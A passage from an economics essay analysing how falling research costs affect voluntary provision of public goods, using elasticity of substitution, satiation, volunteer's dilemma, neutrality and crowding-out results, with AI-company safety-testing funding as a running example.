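In all three cases, the companies end up funding the number of tests that used to be efficient, and the ratio is unchanged. But the loss halves in one case and quadruples in another. So a constant proportional shortfall may be becoming harmless or getting worse, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

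For research that agents can largely do, an outside funder's unit cost is estimated to fall to between 0.12 and 0.51 of its old level. By the same calculation, a fall to 0.12 shrinks the welfare loss to about 35 per cent of what it was if the elasticity is 0.5, but increases it about eightfold if the elasticity is 2. A fall to 0.51 shrinks the loss to about 70 per cent with the lower elasticity and roughly doubles it with the higher.

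The loss can grow even when cheaper research makes people better off. With an elasticity of 2, the four companies' net benefit from voluntary provision rises from $8.4 million to $33.6 million. The most they could achieve rises from $19.2 million to $76.8 million, so they get 44 per cent of the possible benefit both before and after the fall. The loss grows because they miss the same fraction of a larger possible benefit.

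Cornes and Hartley prove that when identical contributors all get the same cut in unit cost, total provision rises and everyone is better off. If the contributors' tastes differ, total provision still rises, but somebody can lose. In Cornes and Hartley's example, two people start with the same income and the same unit cost, and the cost falls by 10 per cent for both. Total provision rises from 0.67 to 0.78. One person switches readily from private goods to the cheaper public good, while the other wants equal quantities of both and responds by contributing less. The first person then bears a larger share of the cost, and their utility falls slightly, from 1.47 to 1.44.

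The elasticity also can't stay above 1 indefinitely as the cost falls. If a test cost $400, an elasticity of 2 would have the four companies voluntarily funding 300,000 tests, and the efficient number would be 4.8 million, costing $1.9 billion. Long before that, the companies would run out of useful things to test, or the bill would become large enough for their incomes to matter. Constant elasticity is a reasonable approximation for a moderate fall in cost, but I wouldn't trust it for a hundredfold one.

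### Two mistakes in reading the figures

In the Cobb–Douglas example, the providers supply 110 units after the fall, which is 11 per cent of the new efficient level. The efficient level before the fall was 100 units. A foundation could easily keep that figure as its target and wrongly conclude that the field was now slightly overfunded.

A target stated as a number of studies or tests, without their cost at the time it was set, may be out of date. Under the Samuelson condition, the target is too low if the combined value of one more study to everyone who benefits exceeds its cost today. A target can still be right after a large fall in cost, but only if further studies would be nearly worthless.

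The opposite error is to treat unchanged spending as unchanged output. The ten providers spend 11 both before and after the fall, but their output rises tenfold, so someone who tracked only their budgets would wrongly conclude that cheaper research had made no difference. Budgets are even more misleading when the elasticity is below 1. The four companies with an elasticity of 0.5 halve their spending but double the number of tests they fund.

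To avoid this, one has to divide spending in each period by the unit cost in that period. Dividing by the hourly price of labour instead would greatly overstate the growth in output.

If we know the unit cost, we can use spending to estimate how the welfare loss has changed. Voluntary spending is p × G_N, and with constant elasticity both spending and the welfare loss vary as p^(1−ε). If the unit cost halves and spending rises by 20 per cent, for example, the elasticity is about 1.26, and the welfare loss has also risen by 20 per cent. So when a funder responds to cheaper research with a bigger budget, the loss from underprovision in that field may be growing. The inference works only if nothing else has changed the demand for research. Budgets for AI safety could also grow because more capable AI systems have made funders more worried, and we could not infer from that growth how funders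 respond to cost.

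## Finding the kind of demand that narrows or widens the shortfall

Unit cost has so far cancelled out of the provision ratio because, with Cobb–Douglas or constant-elasticity demand, a one per cent cut in unit cost raises the quantity demanded by the same percentage at every cost level. Under other assumptions about demand, cheaper provision can close most of the shortfall or make it much worse.

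### How readily providers switch to the public good

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people swap private goods for the public good when their relative cost changes. If σ is 2, a one per cent fall in the cost of the public good makes a provider want about 2 per cent more of it for each unit of private goods. Cobb–Douglas preferences have a σ of exactly 1. A wider family allows any constant value:

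U = [(1 − α) x^ρ + α G^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The marginal benefit of the public good, measured in private goods, is then (α/(1−α)) × (x/G)^(1/σ). It equals p under voluntary provision and p/n at the efficient level. Gaube (2000), in *Group size and free riding when private and public goods are gross substitutes*, describes the efficient level as the quantity everyone would choose if each person faced a personalised price and those prices added up to the cost. With K standing for ((1−α)/α)^σ, the two conditions become:

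- Voluntary provision: x = K p^σ G_N
- Efficient level: x = K (p/n)^σ G*

After paying an equal share of the bill, each provider has w − pG/n left for private goods. Putting this in place of x gives:

G_N = w / (K p^σ + p/n)

G* = w / (K p^σ n^(−σ) + p/n)

Dividing one by the other, and cancelling a p, gives the provision ratio:

R = (K p^(σ−1) n^(−σ) + 1/n) / (K p^(σ−1) + 1/n)

When σ is 1, p^(σ−1) equals 1 at any cost, and the formula reduces to the Cobb–Douglas benchmark. When σ is above 1, p^(σ−1) shrinks towards zero as the cost falls, and R rises towards 1. When σ is below 1, p^(σ−1) grows without limit as the cost falls, and R falls towards n^(−σ).

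The table shows this for ten providers with α = 0.5. Voluntary and efficient provision have the same unit cost, so R is also the ratio of the two spending shares.

| σ | p | Share of income spent voluntarily | Efficient share | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9% | 91% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 50% | 99% | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 91% | 99.9% | 0.91 |
| 1 | any | 9% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9% | 24% | 0.38 |
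| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3% | 9% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 0.32 |

With a σ of 2, providers respond to a lower cost by moving money from private goods to the public good. Voluntary spending can grow a lot, while the efficient budget already takes 91 per cent of income at the start and can hardly grow, so voluntary provision gets closer to the efficient level.

With a σ of 0.5, providers spend part of the saving on private goods, so both the voluntary and the efficient budgets for the public good shrink. The voluntary budget shrinks slightly faster because a fall in cost works like a rise in income, and some of that extra income goes back into the public good. This effect is stronger at the efficient level, where people spend more on the good.

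The formula has a simpler form that makes its limits clearer. If s is the share of their combined income that providers voluntarily spend on the public good, then:

R = s + (1 − s) × n^(−σ)

So the ratio R is a weighted average of 1 and n^(−σ), and cost affects it only by changing s. A high σ therefore closes the shortfall only if providers spend most of their budgets on the public good, which is hard to imagine for most public goods. If α is 0.1 instead of 0.5 and σ is still 2, the ten providers initially spend about 0.1 per cent of their income on the good. A tenfold fall in cost raises this to 1.2 per cent, and R rises only from 0.011 to 0.022.

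When σ is low, the same arithmetic means that R can fall by at most the share of income that providers were spending before the cost fell. If they were spending 1 per cent, R can fall by at most 0.01. For a public good that takes up a tiny part of everyone's budget, σ greatly affects the size of the shortfall but barely affects how the shortfall changes with cost.

A low σ also means a smaller shortfall to begin with. If people want private goods and the public good in fixed proportions, σ is zero and R is 1, because nobody wants more of one without more of the other. Cost may then have little effect on who contributes. Matsushima and Shinohara (2012), in *Private Provision of Public Goods That Are Complements for Private Goods*, model open-source software as a strong complement to what its contributors already own. In their model, whether someone contributes depends on how much of the private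 good they start with, not on how efficiently they can produce the public good.

Increasing group size has the opposite effect to lowering cost. Gaube proves that free riding gets worse as groups grow when private and public goods are "gross substitutes", meaning that people don't buy more private goods when the public good gets cheaper. In the family of preferences used here, that requires a σ of at least 1. So the groups that do worst as they grow are also the ones that a large enough fall in cost could help most.

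The ratio can fall without leaving anyone worse off. Hattori (2005) finds in *Is Technological Progress Pareto-Improving for a World with Global Public Goods?* that when private and public goods are close complements, any technological progress makes every country better off. When they are substitutes, progress can harm the country that makes it, the other countries, or all of them.

### When there is a limit to what anyone can use

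If spending on the public good is too small for income to matter, voluntary provision is D(p) and the efficient level is D(p/n). When cost falls by one per cent, the percentage rise in voluntary provision equals the elasticity of demand at p, and the percentage rise in the efficient level equals the elasticity at p/n. The shortfall, as a share of the efficient level, therefore narrows if demand is less elastic at the lower price, p/n, and widens if it is more elastic there.

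Satiation is the clearest case of narrowing. Suppose the marginal benefit to each provider is 1 − G, so that nobody has any use for more than one unit. Then G_N = 1 − p, G* = 1 − p/n, and:

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/n)

With ten providers, R rises from 0.11 at a cost of 0.9 to 0.53 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.1. The welfare loss falls faster than the shortfall, because the number of missing units and the value of each one both shrink in proportion to p. The loss equals (n−1)²p²/(2n), which is 3.28, 1.01 and 0.04 at the same three costs.

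The four companies' demand for safety tests also has such a limit, at the 50th test. When the cost of a test falls from $40,000 to $10,000, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.94 and the welfare loss drops from $840,000 to $42,000. Unlike a high σ, satiation closes the shortfall without requiring anyone to spend a large part of their income.

Cornes and Sandler also considered satiation, using a "bliss point" beyond which people want no more of the public good. In their diagram, voluntary provision and the optimum converge as the group grows from two people to four, because the extra contributions move the group towards the bliss point. They concluded that a Nash equilibrium need not be inefficient in a large group. In the example above, however, adding people would not raise voluntary provision, and only a fall in cost brings it closer to the limit.

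Satiation can also be abrupt. Funashima (2022), in *Efficiency and group size in the voluntary provision of public goods with threshold preference*, studies goods whose marginal benefit hardly declines until the total nears a threshold, and then drops almost to zero. He finds much less inefficiency with such preferences. Providers who would buy up to the threshold at the full cost would buy very little more at an nth of that cost.

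But a lower cost can also make new uses worthwhile. Suppose the four companies could run 1,000 routine checks as well as the tests. Each check costs the same as a test and is worth $3,000 to each company. At $40,000 nobody should run the checks, because each is worth only $12,000 to the four companies together. At $10,000 all 1,000 are worth running, and the efficient total of tests and checks rises to 1,048.

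But no company would pay $10,000 for a benefit of $3,000, so voluntary provision stays at 45. The ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.04, and the welfare loss rises from $840,000 to about $2 million. If the cost then fell to $2,500, the companies would fund all the checks and the ratio would be almost 1. The same technology can therefore widen a shortfall early in its development and close it later.

### Goods that come whole or not at all

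Some public goods, such as mathematical proofs, are usually useless until they are complete. Suppose such a good costs C and is worth v to each of n providers. It is worth producing if C is below nv, but a single provider will pay for it only if C is below v.

With ten providers and a v of $100,000, the good is not worth producing at a cost of $1.2 million, so there is no shortfall. If the cost falls to $300,000, the good is worth producing but nobody will pay for it alone, so the shortfall is total unless some providers agree to share the cost. At $80,000, a single provider would gain from paying the full cost.

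In the middle range, a lower cost reduces the number of providers who have to agree. Four could split $300,000 and each come out ahead, while $150,000 would take only two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, such a subgroup faces its own collective action problem, and resentment of the many free-riders outside it may make agreement harder. When the cost falls below v, providers no longer need an agreement.

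Climate policy has an example of each kind. Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, observes that cutting emissions is expensive and needs broad cooperation, so free-riding has held it back. Reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth is cheap enough for one country to do alone, though Barrett warns about the consequences. When the cost is below v, there is one less obstacle to provision, but one party can also act without asking anyone else.

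Even when any provider would gain by acting alone, each would prefer somebody else to do it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this as a game in which everyone decides at the same time whether to act, and one volunteer is enough. The game has equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers, but people who cannot communicate cannot agree on who it will be. If they all reason alike, each volunteers with the same probability.

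That probability must leave each person indifferent between the two choices. Volunteering gives v − C for certain. Waiting gives v unless all n − 1 others also wait, so the chance of their all waiting must be C/v. The chance that nobody at all volunteers is therefore:

(C/v)^(n/(n−1))

In a group of ten, the probability that nobody volunteers is 0.46 when the cost of volunteering is half the benefit and 0.04 when it is a twentieth of the benefit. But cheaper provision also causes duplication. The expected number of volunteers rises from 0.7 to 2.8, and only one is needed, so any others waste their money.

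The two problems together determine the welfare loss. Diekmann notes that in this equilibrium nobody expects to gain more than the v − C they could get by volunteering for certain. Ten people therefore expect to gain 10(v − C) in total, but they would gain 10v − C if exactly one volunteered. The welfare loss is the difference, 9C, so a tenfold fall in C reduces it tenfold.

In Diekmann's game, larger groups are more likely to fail. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) changes one assumption, so that the cost to each volunteer falls as more people volunteer. Larger groups may then be more likely to succeed if the cost of volunteering is low enough.

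Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested the effect of cost on 648 people, who each made a single decision. A volunteer secured €10 for everyone in the group, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Of the three-person groups, 67 per cent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher one. The formula predicts 65 and 28 per cent.

In groups of 15 or more, somebody always volunteered, at either cost. The formula predicts only a 52 per cent chance of success for a group of 15 at the lower cost, which was much too low. But in one group of 103 people, about 22 paid €5 each when one would have been enough. Only one group of about 100 played at each cost, and neither cost was low compared with the benefit, so we can learn little from the experiment about very cheap provision.

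People also differ in how much they value the good, and a lower cost brings in some who would not have acted before even if nobody else could. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave everyone in a group except one a $10 bonus, and let them give up part of it so that the unlucky person would get the rest of a bonus too. When only one person could help, 40 to 42 per cent declined if helping cost $4, and 17 to 21 per cent declined if it cost $1.

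### When private goods get cheaper too

So far only the public good has become cheaper. If private goods have a unit cost of a, then p/a replaces p in the formula for R. When both costs fall to a tenth, people can afford ten times as much of everything, but p/a doesn't change, so neither does R, whatever the value of σ. In the earlier table, a tenfold fall in p raised R from 0.10 to 0.505 when σ was 2. R would have stayed at 0.10 if private goods had also become ten times cheaper.

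If private goods fall in cost faster than the public good, the effects of σ reverse. An example is the AI company for which safety research became cheaper in dollars but 2.3 times as expensive relative to capability research. With ten such companies and the same preferences as in the table, R would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 if σ were 2, and rise from 0.38 to 0.41 if σ were 0.5.

Cornes and Hartley trace this to the individual provider's budget. For any given total of the public good, the amount a provider wants to spend on private goods is proportional to a^(1−σ), where a is the cost of private goods. If that cost halves and σ is 2, the provider wants to spend twice as much on private goods and so contributes less to the public good. If σ is 0.5, the provider wants to spend 29 per cent less on private goods and so contributes more. The contribution stays the same in the Cobb–Douglas case, where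 σ is 1.

Cornes and Hartley show that when one contributor's private goods get cheaper, total provision falls and everyone else is worse off if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, total provision rises and everyone gains. They add that the results are less clear-cut for other kinds of preferences.

When income has no effect on demand for the public good, cutting its cost and the cost of other goods by the same proportion doesn't raise the quantity provided. If safety tests and the four companies' other projects all become four times cheaper, the companies still fund 30 tests.

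### Telling the cases apart

Records of spending and output before and after a fall in cost can rule out some of these cases. The table shows what happens with the ten providers from the earlier examples when the unit cost halves from 0.2 to 0.1 and the price of private goods stays the same.

| Demand | Change in voluntary output | Change in voluntary spending | R before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
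| σ = 2 | +200% | +50% | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| σ = 1 | +100% | none | 0.18 to 0.18 |
| σ = 0.5 | +43% | −28% | 0.35 to 0.34 |
| Satiation | +13% | −44% | 0.82 to 0.91 |

With a constant σ, spending rises only if σ is above 1, but even then R may rise very little. Suppose the unit cost halves and ten providers raise their spending on the good from 1 per cent of their income to 1.2 per cent. That implies a σ of about 1.27, and R rises only from 0.064 to 0.066. The share of income spent on the good is a better guide to R than whether that share is rising or falling.

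Spending falls both when σ is below 1 and when providers are close to satiation, although the ratio moves in opposite directions. The growth in output shows which case applies, especially after a second fall in cost. If the cost halved again to 0.05, output would rise by another 43 per cent with a σ of 0.5, but by less than 6 per cent near satiation.

Unchanged spending suggests a σ of 1 only if the good has become cheaper relative to the other things its providers buy. If everything has become cheaper at the same rate, spending stays the same whatever σ is. For a good that comes whole or not at all, the pattern to look for is a jump from no provision to one or more versions, followed by duplicates as the cost continues to fall.

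What providers buy can still be a poor guide to what the group should buy, because the efficient level depends on what they would want at 1/n of the present cost. When the cost falls to $10,000, the four companies go from 30 tests to 45 and spend the same amount whether or not the 1,000 routine checks exist, but the ratio is 0.94 without the checks and 0.04 with them. Telling the two cases apart requires finding out what further work would be worth to everyone who would use it, including the people who pay for none of it.

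## Working out who gets the cheaper technology and how other providers respond

In most of the calculations so far, every provider had the same unit cost, and it fell for everyone at once. But new technology rarely reaches all providers equally. One AI company may have research agents that its rivals lack, and one university group may get free computing while another pays full price. How much total provision rises depends on whether such help makes further research cheaper or only pays for research that would have happened anyway, and on how much other providers cut back.

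### Why moving money among contributors changes nothing

Warr showed that moving income among contributors to a public good leaves total provision unchanged, a result known as neutrality, which Bergstrom, Blume and Varian later generalised. It holds even if the person who gains income cares much less about the public good than the person who loses it. Economists had previously assumed that it mattered who had the money, because people differ in how much of an extra dollar they would give.

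The proof needs only the contributors' budgets. A contributor stops giving when their marginal benefit has fallen to p. For any given total G, this rule fixes how much contributor i spends on private goods, which we can call x_i(G). It rises with G, because people who are better off want more of both kinds of good. The rest of the contributor's income, w_i, pays for their contribution of g_i units:

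w_i = x_i(G) + p × g_i

Adding up these budgets for all the contributors, with W for their total income, gives:

W = x_1(G) + x_2(G) + … + pG

Individual incomes no longer appear in the equation. The right-hand side rises with G, so only one value of G fits a given W. Moving money among the contributors doesn't change W, so it doesn't change G or anyone's spending on private goods. If $1,000 moves from one contributor to another, the first therefore gives $1,000 less and the second gives $1,000 more. If a government instead taxes the contributors a total of $1,000 and spends the money on the public good, they give $1,000 less, so the government's spending crowds out their contributions dollar for dollar.

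Faias and colleagues find that a contributor gains as much when an extra dollar goes to another contributor as when they receive it themselves. Contributors with the same tastes also end up equally well off, however unequal their initial incomes.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- All the contributors must have the same unit cost, or there is no common p in the sum.
- The same people must contribute before and after the change. Someone who loses $1,000 must have been giving at least that much, because nobody can give less than zero.
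- Nobody can get a private benefit from giving, such as warm glow (satisfaction from one's own act of giving). Otherwise private spending would depend on a person's own gift as well as on the total.

Warr adds that the proof for a single public good does not extend directly to two or more. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails if contributors take account of how their giving affects the relative prices of private goods. According to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, if contributors don't know each other's incomes, a unit of government provision can displace less than one unit of private contributions, exactly one, or more than one.

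Safety research does not meet at least two of these conditions, since its providers have different costs and many want credit for what they fund. The theorem still shows which kinds of help other providers are likely to offset.

### Gifts and price cuts

Suppose ten people contribute to a public good, and each would put half of any extra income into it if acting alone. An outsider now gives them one unit. In the summed budgets, this has the same effect as adding the value of the unit to W. Cornes and Hartley work out how much the total rises for each unit given, where a is the share of extra income that each contributor would put into the good:

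Rise in G = a / (a + (1 − a) × n)

With ten contributors and an a of 0.5, the total rises by 0.5/5.5, or 1/11 of a unit. Each contributor gives 1/11 of a unit less, so 10/11 of the gift goes to private spending. With 100 contributors, the total rises by only 1/101 of a unit. A single reluctant contributor keeps the response small, because the total always rises by less than that person would have added alone. If nine contributors would put half of their extra income into the good and the tenth only 5 per cent, the gift raises the total by 1/29 of a unit.

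Contributors do not offset a price cut in this way. Suppose the ten have Cobb–Douglas preferences and an income of 100 each, and the good costs 1 per unit. Together they supply 90.9 units. If an outsider offers to pay a tenth of the cost of every unit, they supply 101 units and the outsider pays 10.1. If the outsider had given the 10.1 as a gift instead, supply would have risen by only 0.9 units. The offer adds more because each contributor keeps giving until their marginal benefit from another unit falls to 0.9, whereas with a gift they still stop at 1.

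Contributors can also cut each other's costs. Faias and colleagues describe a scheme in which two contributors subsidise each other, and the right subsidies bring them to the efficient level. If the two are identical, each should pay half of the other's costs. Each then buys the good at p/2, the price at which voluntary purchases by two people reach the efficient level.

When demand for the good doesn't depend on income, gifts have no effect on the total until they become very large. The four companies from earlier examples fund 30 safety tests at $40,000 each. If a charity pays for five tests, the companies fund 25 and the total is still 30. The total would rise only if the charity paid for more than 30 tests, and the companies would then pay for none.

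Free AI credits for safety researchers can work like a gift or a price cut. Suppose AI accounts for $6,000 of the $40,000 cost of each test, and a cloud computing company offers credits that researchers can use only for these tests. A pool of $180,000 covers 30 tests. The 31st would still cost the four companies the full $40,000, so they stop at 30 and keep the $180,000 they save. A pool of $198,000 covers 33 tests. The 31st, 32nd and 33rd now cost the companies $34,000 each, and they fund all three. The last $18,000 of credits is therefore responsible for all the extra tests.

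A donor should therefore ask whether the credits cover less work than the researchers would have done without them. If so, the credits act like cash for whoever funds the research, who can cut the budget by the same amount. Credits that researchers can use for anything are also closer to cash, because using them on a safety test means giving up some other project. A general fall in the price of AI has neither problem, since it lowers the cost of the next test no matter how many tests people have already run.

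### When only one provider gets the technology

Cornes and Hartley prove that if one contributor's unit cost falls and nobody else's does, total provision rises and every other contributor gains. The contributor whose cost fell may end up worse off.

In their example, four players each have an income of 1, and each player's utility is private goods multiplied by the public good. As long as everyone contributes, total provision is one-fifth of the sum of 1/c over the four players, where c is a player's unit cost. The table shows what happens when player 1's cost falls from 1 while the others' stay at 1.

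| Player 1's unit cost | Total provision | Player 1 contributes | Each other player contributes | Player 1's utility | Each other player's utility | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

When player 1's cost halves, the other three stop contributing and player 1 supplies all of the public good. Its spending on the good rises from 0.2 to 0.5 of its income, but the total supplied rises only from 0.8 to 1.0, so player 1's utility falls from 0.64 to 0.50. The others keep their whole income and enjoy more of the public good.

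Once the other players have stopped contributing, they can't cut back any more, so player 1 also gains from further falls in its cost. It regains its original utility when its cost reaches 0.39. For research that agents can largely do, an outside funder's unit cost was estimated to fall to between 0.12 and 0.51 of its old level. In this example, a provider that alone had the technology would be worse off than before at 0.51, but would more than triple its utility at 0.12. With only two players, player 1 gains when its cost halves, because only one other player can cut back.

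The last column of the table shows how the proportional shortfall changes. The efficient level is 2/c, where c is now the lowest unit cost in the group, because the cheapest provider should do all the work and the others should help pay for it. When player 1's cost halves, the efficient level doubles from 2 to 4, but voluntary provision rises by only a quarter, so R falls from 0.40 to 0.25. If all four players got the technology, total provision would be 1.6 and R would stay at 0.40. So with Cobb–Douglas preferences, cheaper technology leaves the proportional shortfall unchanged if every provider gets it, but worsens the shortfall if only one does.

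Player 1 would also prefer to share. Its utility is 1.28 when all four costs are 0.5, compared with 0.50 when it alone has the technology.

Another remedy is for the others to pay the low-cost provider. Suppose a funder whose tests cost $40,000 gives $40,000 to one whose tests cost $20,000. At first, the giver runs one test fewer and the recipient runs two more. Both then cut back a little because the total has risen, but Cornes and Hartley prove that, if both keep contributing, some of the increase remains and everyone is better off, including the giver. A foundation that pays for slow, expensive research might therefore do better to give some of its money to a group that uses agents well.

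### Reasons to refuse, hide or share a cheaper method

A provider may prefer not to have a cheaper technology if the lower cost would leave it worse off. *Technological Transfers in Global Climate Policy* (Buchholz, Dippl and Eichenseer, 2015) discusses this problem, which economists have known about since 1994. A country may do better with an expensive way of cutting emissions even when it could adopt a cheaper one for free. The expensive method commits the country to cutting little, so other countries cut more. It can also help the country in later negotiations, since everyone knows it will do little if the talks fail.

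Buchholz and colleagues reach a more optimistic result in their own model, where the innovator can share its technology. With ten countries and the same utility function as in the four-player example, a small improvement that costs nothing to develop still harms a country that keeps it to itself. The country gains if at least five others get the improvement too. If all nine others get it, the innovator benefits even if each one's productivity rises by only a little over four ninths as much as its own. They conclude that giving green patents away may be a clever strategic move.

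However, the countries that keep the old technology gain most, so each would rather leave adoption to the others. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that financial aid or side benefits, such as cleaner local air, might persuade countries to adopt the new technology. Elsayyad and Morath (2016), in *Technology transfers for climate change*, give another reason to share technology. Countries may delay contributing while they wait for better information, and cheaper technology can lead them to contribute earlier, which reduces the burden on the country that shared it.

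An AI company is unlikely to turn down cheap research agents for strategic reasons, because the same agents speed up its commercial work. More plausibly, a company that could produce safety results at a tenth of the usual cost might keep quiet about it, in case governments and foundations decided to leave the work to the company. But the model also implies a reason to be open. If the company published its methods for running agents, or let outside researchers use its AI models cheaply, universities and rivals could afford to do more of the research themselves. The model leaves out the important risk that a competitor could use the same methods for capability research.

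A provider can also lose when everyone's costs fall equally. In Cornes and Hartley's example of a 10 per cent fall, the person who shifts spending to the cheaper good less readily cuts their contribution from 0.33 units to 0.24, while the other person raises theirs from 0.33 to 0.54. Similarly, slower rivals might leave more of the work to an AI company that moves money quickly into cheaper safety research.

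### Large groups and dominant funders

As a group grows, most of its members may stop contributing. If everyone has the same tastes, people with incomes below a certain threshold give nothing, and everyone else gives all of their income above the threshold. As more people join, total provision rises, which makes giving less worthwhile and raises the threshold.

For example, suppose half the members of a group have an income of 150 and the other half have 100. Suppose also that each would spend half their income on the public good if alone. In a group of two, the threshold is 83, so the richer member gives 67 and the poorer one gives 17. In a group of four, the threshold is 100, so the two poorer members give nothing. When incomes vary more finely, the threshold keeps rising towards the highest income as the group grows.

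Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved that in the standard model the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. He took this as a reason to reject the model as a description of charity. National surveys at the time found that more than 85 per cent of households gave something, so people must have other motives for giving.

Differences in taste can have the same effect in a small group. If one of the four companies values every test at $10,000 more than the others do, it funds tests up to the 35th. Another test is then worth less than $30,000 to each of the others, so at a price of $40,000 per test they contribute nothing, and the company that values tests more pays for everything.

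Public goods that several countries supply show a milder version of this pattern. Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, set out an argument from the theory of military alliances. Suppose that one nation is twice the size of another and contributes exactly twice as much. Doing a little more would then cost both nations the same but benefit the large one twice as much. They can't both have chosen the contribution that is best for them, so the large nation must give more than twice as much. Chen and Zeckhauser tested this on countries' pledges before the 2015 Paris climate conference and found that larger nations pledged much more in proportion to their national income. Neither a country's vulnerability to climate change nor its income per person altered the pattern.

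Small nations still pledged something. In Chen and Zeckhauser's model, contributing can bring private benefits, and each provider's costs rise as it does more, which leaves some of the work for others. A safety team with a limited number of experienced people is in a similar position, because each extra project stretches them further. AI agents are easier to add than experienced staff, so they could keep costs from rising so steeply. The largest provider might then do even more of the work and the small ones less.

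When one funder pays for everything, total provision depends on that funder's income and costs. If it would put half of any extra income into the good, giving it $1 million raises spending on the good by $500,000. With ten contributors, the same gift would raise spending by only about $91,000. A fall in the smaller funders' costs may have no effect. In the example with one keen company, the other three would not pay for any tests unless their cost per test fell below $30,000.

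People who contribute nothing may gain by giving money to the dominant funder. Suppose nine of them each give $1, and the funder spends half of the $9 on the public good. Each has paid $1 for an extra $4.50 of the good, and gains if they value each dollar's worth at more than about 22 cents. Faias and colleagues point out that this takes collective action, since nobody would do it alone. But it gets easier as the number of non-contributors rises.

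Relying on one funder is less risky in this model than it looks, because other funders make up much of the loss if it leaves. If the keenest company left, the total would fall from 35 tests to 30, all funded by the other three. But the model leaves out the years they might take in practice to hire staff and learn which projects to back.

### How much crowding out happens in practice

Laboratory experiments can reproduce most of the theorem's conditions. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, an experiment designed to test neutrality, moving income within a group did not change the group's total contribution. Individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts, but the total can still stay the same if the smaller cuts by those who lost income offset the smaller increases by those who gained it.

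Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the effect of a tax in an experiment with 108 economics students. They played in groups of three for 20 rounds, changing groups every four rounds. Each student had seven tokens per round to keep or put into a shared fund. Given the payoffs, the Nash equilibrium was for each student to contribute three tokens, and the efficient choice was six. In some groups, a tax put two of each student's tokens into the fund. The equilibrium was still three tokens per student, including the tax, so in theory students would give two fewer of their own.

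Untaxed students contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and taxed students contributed 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax therefore raised the total by 0.57 tokens per student, because taxed students reduced their voluntary contributions by 71.5 per cent of the tax. In the last round with each group, when students had no future rounds with the same partners, the reduction was 84 per cent.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the tax ruled out contributions of nothing or one token, which untaxed students chose about 16 per cent of the time. Raising each of those contributions to two tokens would lift the untaxed average by about 0.25, nearly half of the gap. But the tax also made generous choices more common. Taxed students put in four tokens or more 39 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for untaxed students. Andreoni suggests that people who like giving may give more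 when they know that everyone else in the group has to contribute something.

Studies of real charities give a wider range of results. Andreoni reports earlier estimates, from data on charitable giving, that government support crowds out private donations worth between 5 and 28 per cent of its value. Andreoni and Payne (2008), in *Crowding out Both Sides of the Philanthropy Market*, put the figure at about 56 per cent, using data on almost 3,100 charities. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used data on more than 8,000 charities and found about 75 per cent.

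This is weaker support for neutrality than it looks, because most of the crowding out has a different cause. In the theory, donors give less because someone else has provided more, but Andreoni and Payne attribute at least 70 per cent of the crowding out to charities that cut their fundraising after receiving a grant. NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that for every $1,000 in grants, donors themselves gave an estimated $41 more, but the charity spent $141 less on fundraising, which cost it $757 in donations. On these figures, the charity still ends up with about $425 more for its work, counting the fundraising money it saved.

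In reviews that combine many studies, the estimated effect of government support on private donations depends heavily on the method. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, reports that an extra $1 of government support reduces private donations by an average of $0.64 in experiments, but goes with a rise of $0.06 in other data. About two thirds of the estimates show crowding out and one third show the opposite. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, which pools 637 results from 60 studies, finds almost no correlation between grants and donations. *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review from the labour economics institute IZA, also finds little evidence of crowding out.

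Neither experiments nor field studies settle how much crowding out occurs. Experiments probably overstate it because they remove most of what makes real donors loyal to a cause. Outside the laboratory, a cause that becomes more urgent may attract government grants and private donations at the same time, which would hide any crowding out. The pooled results vary with whether a study corrects for this kind of problem.

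A funder who makes an outright gift to safety research might therefore plan on losing between zero and about three quarters of the gift's value, rather than the ten elevenths in the ten-contributor model. The loss may come as much from the recipient raising less money as from other funders giving less. A research group with a year of free computing may write fewer grant applications, just as charities with grants hold fewer appeals. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a government grant with new private donations, and a company that gives away AI credits could set a similar condition.

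## Allowing for what providers gain themselves

In the standard model, providers pay for research only because it raises the total. Many providers also get a benefit from their own contribution, one that nobody else shares. A company that runs a safety test trains its staff, and a donor who pays for one may enjoy having helped. Such benefits raise voluntary provision and can change how provision responds to a fall in cost.

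### One purchase, two benefits

Cornes and Sandler analyse joint products, where a single purchase yields a private benefit and a public one. Each unit costs p and produces β units of something that only the buyer enjoys, along with γ units of the public good. If MB_x and MB_G are the buyer's marginal benefits from the two, the buyer continues until:

p = β × MB_x + γ × MB_G

The weights are the amounts of each product that come with one purchase. In the standard model, β is zero. A private benefit makes the right-hand side larger at any given total, so buyers buy more. To find the efficient level, we count the private benefit once, because only the buyer gets it, and the public benefit n times.

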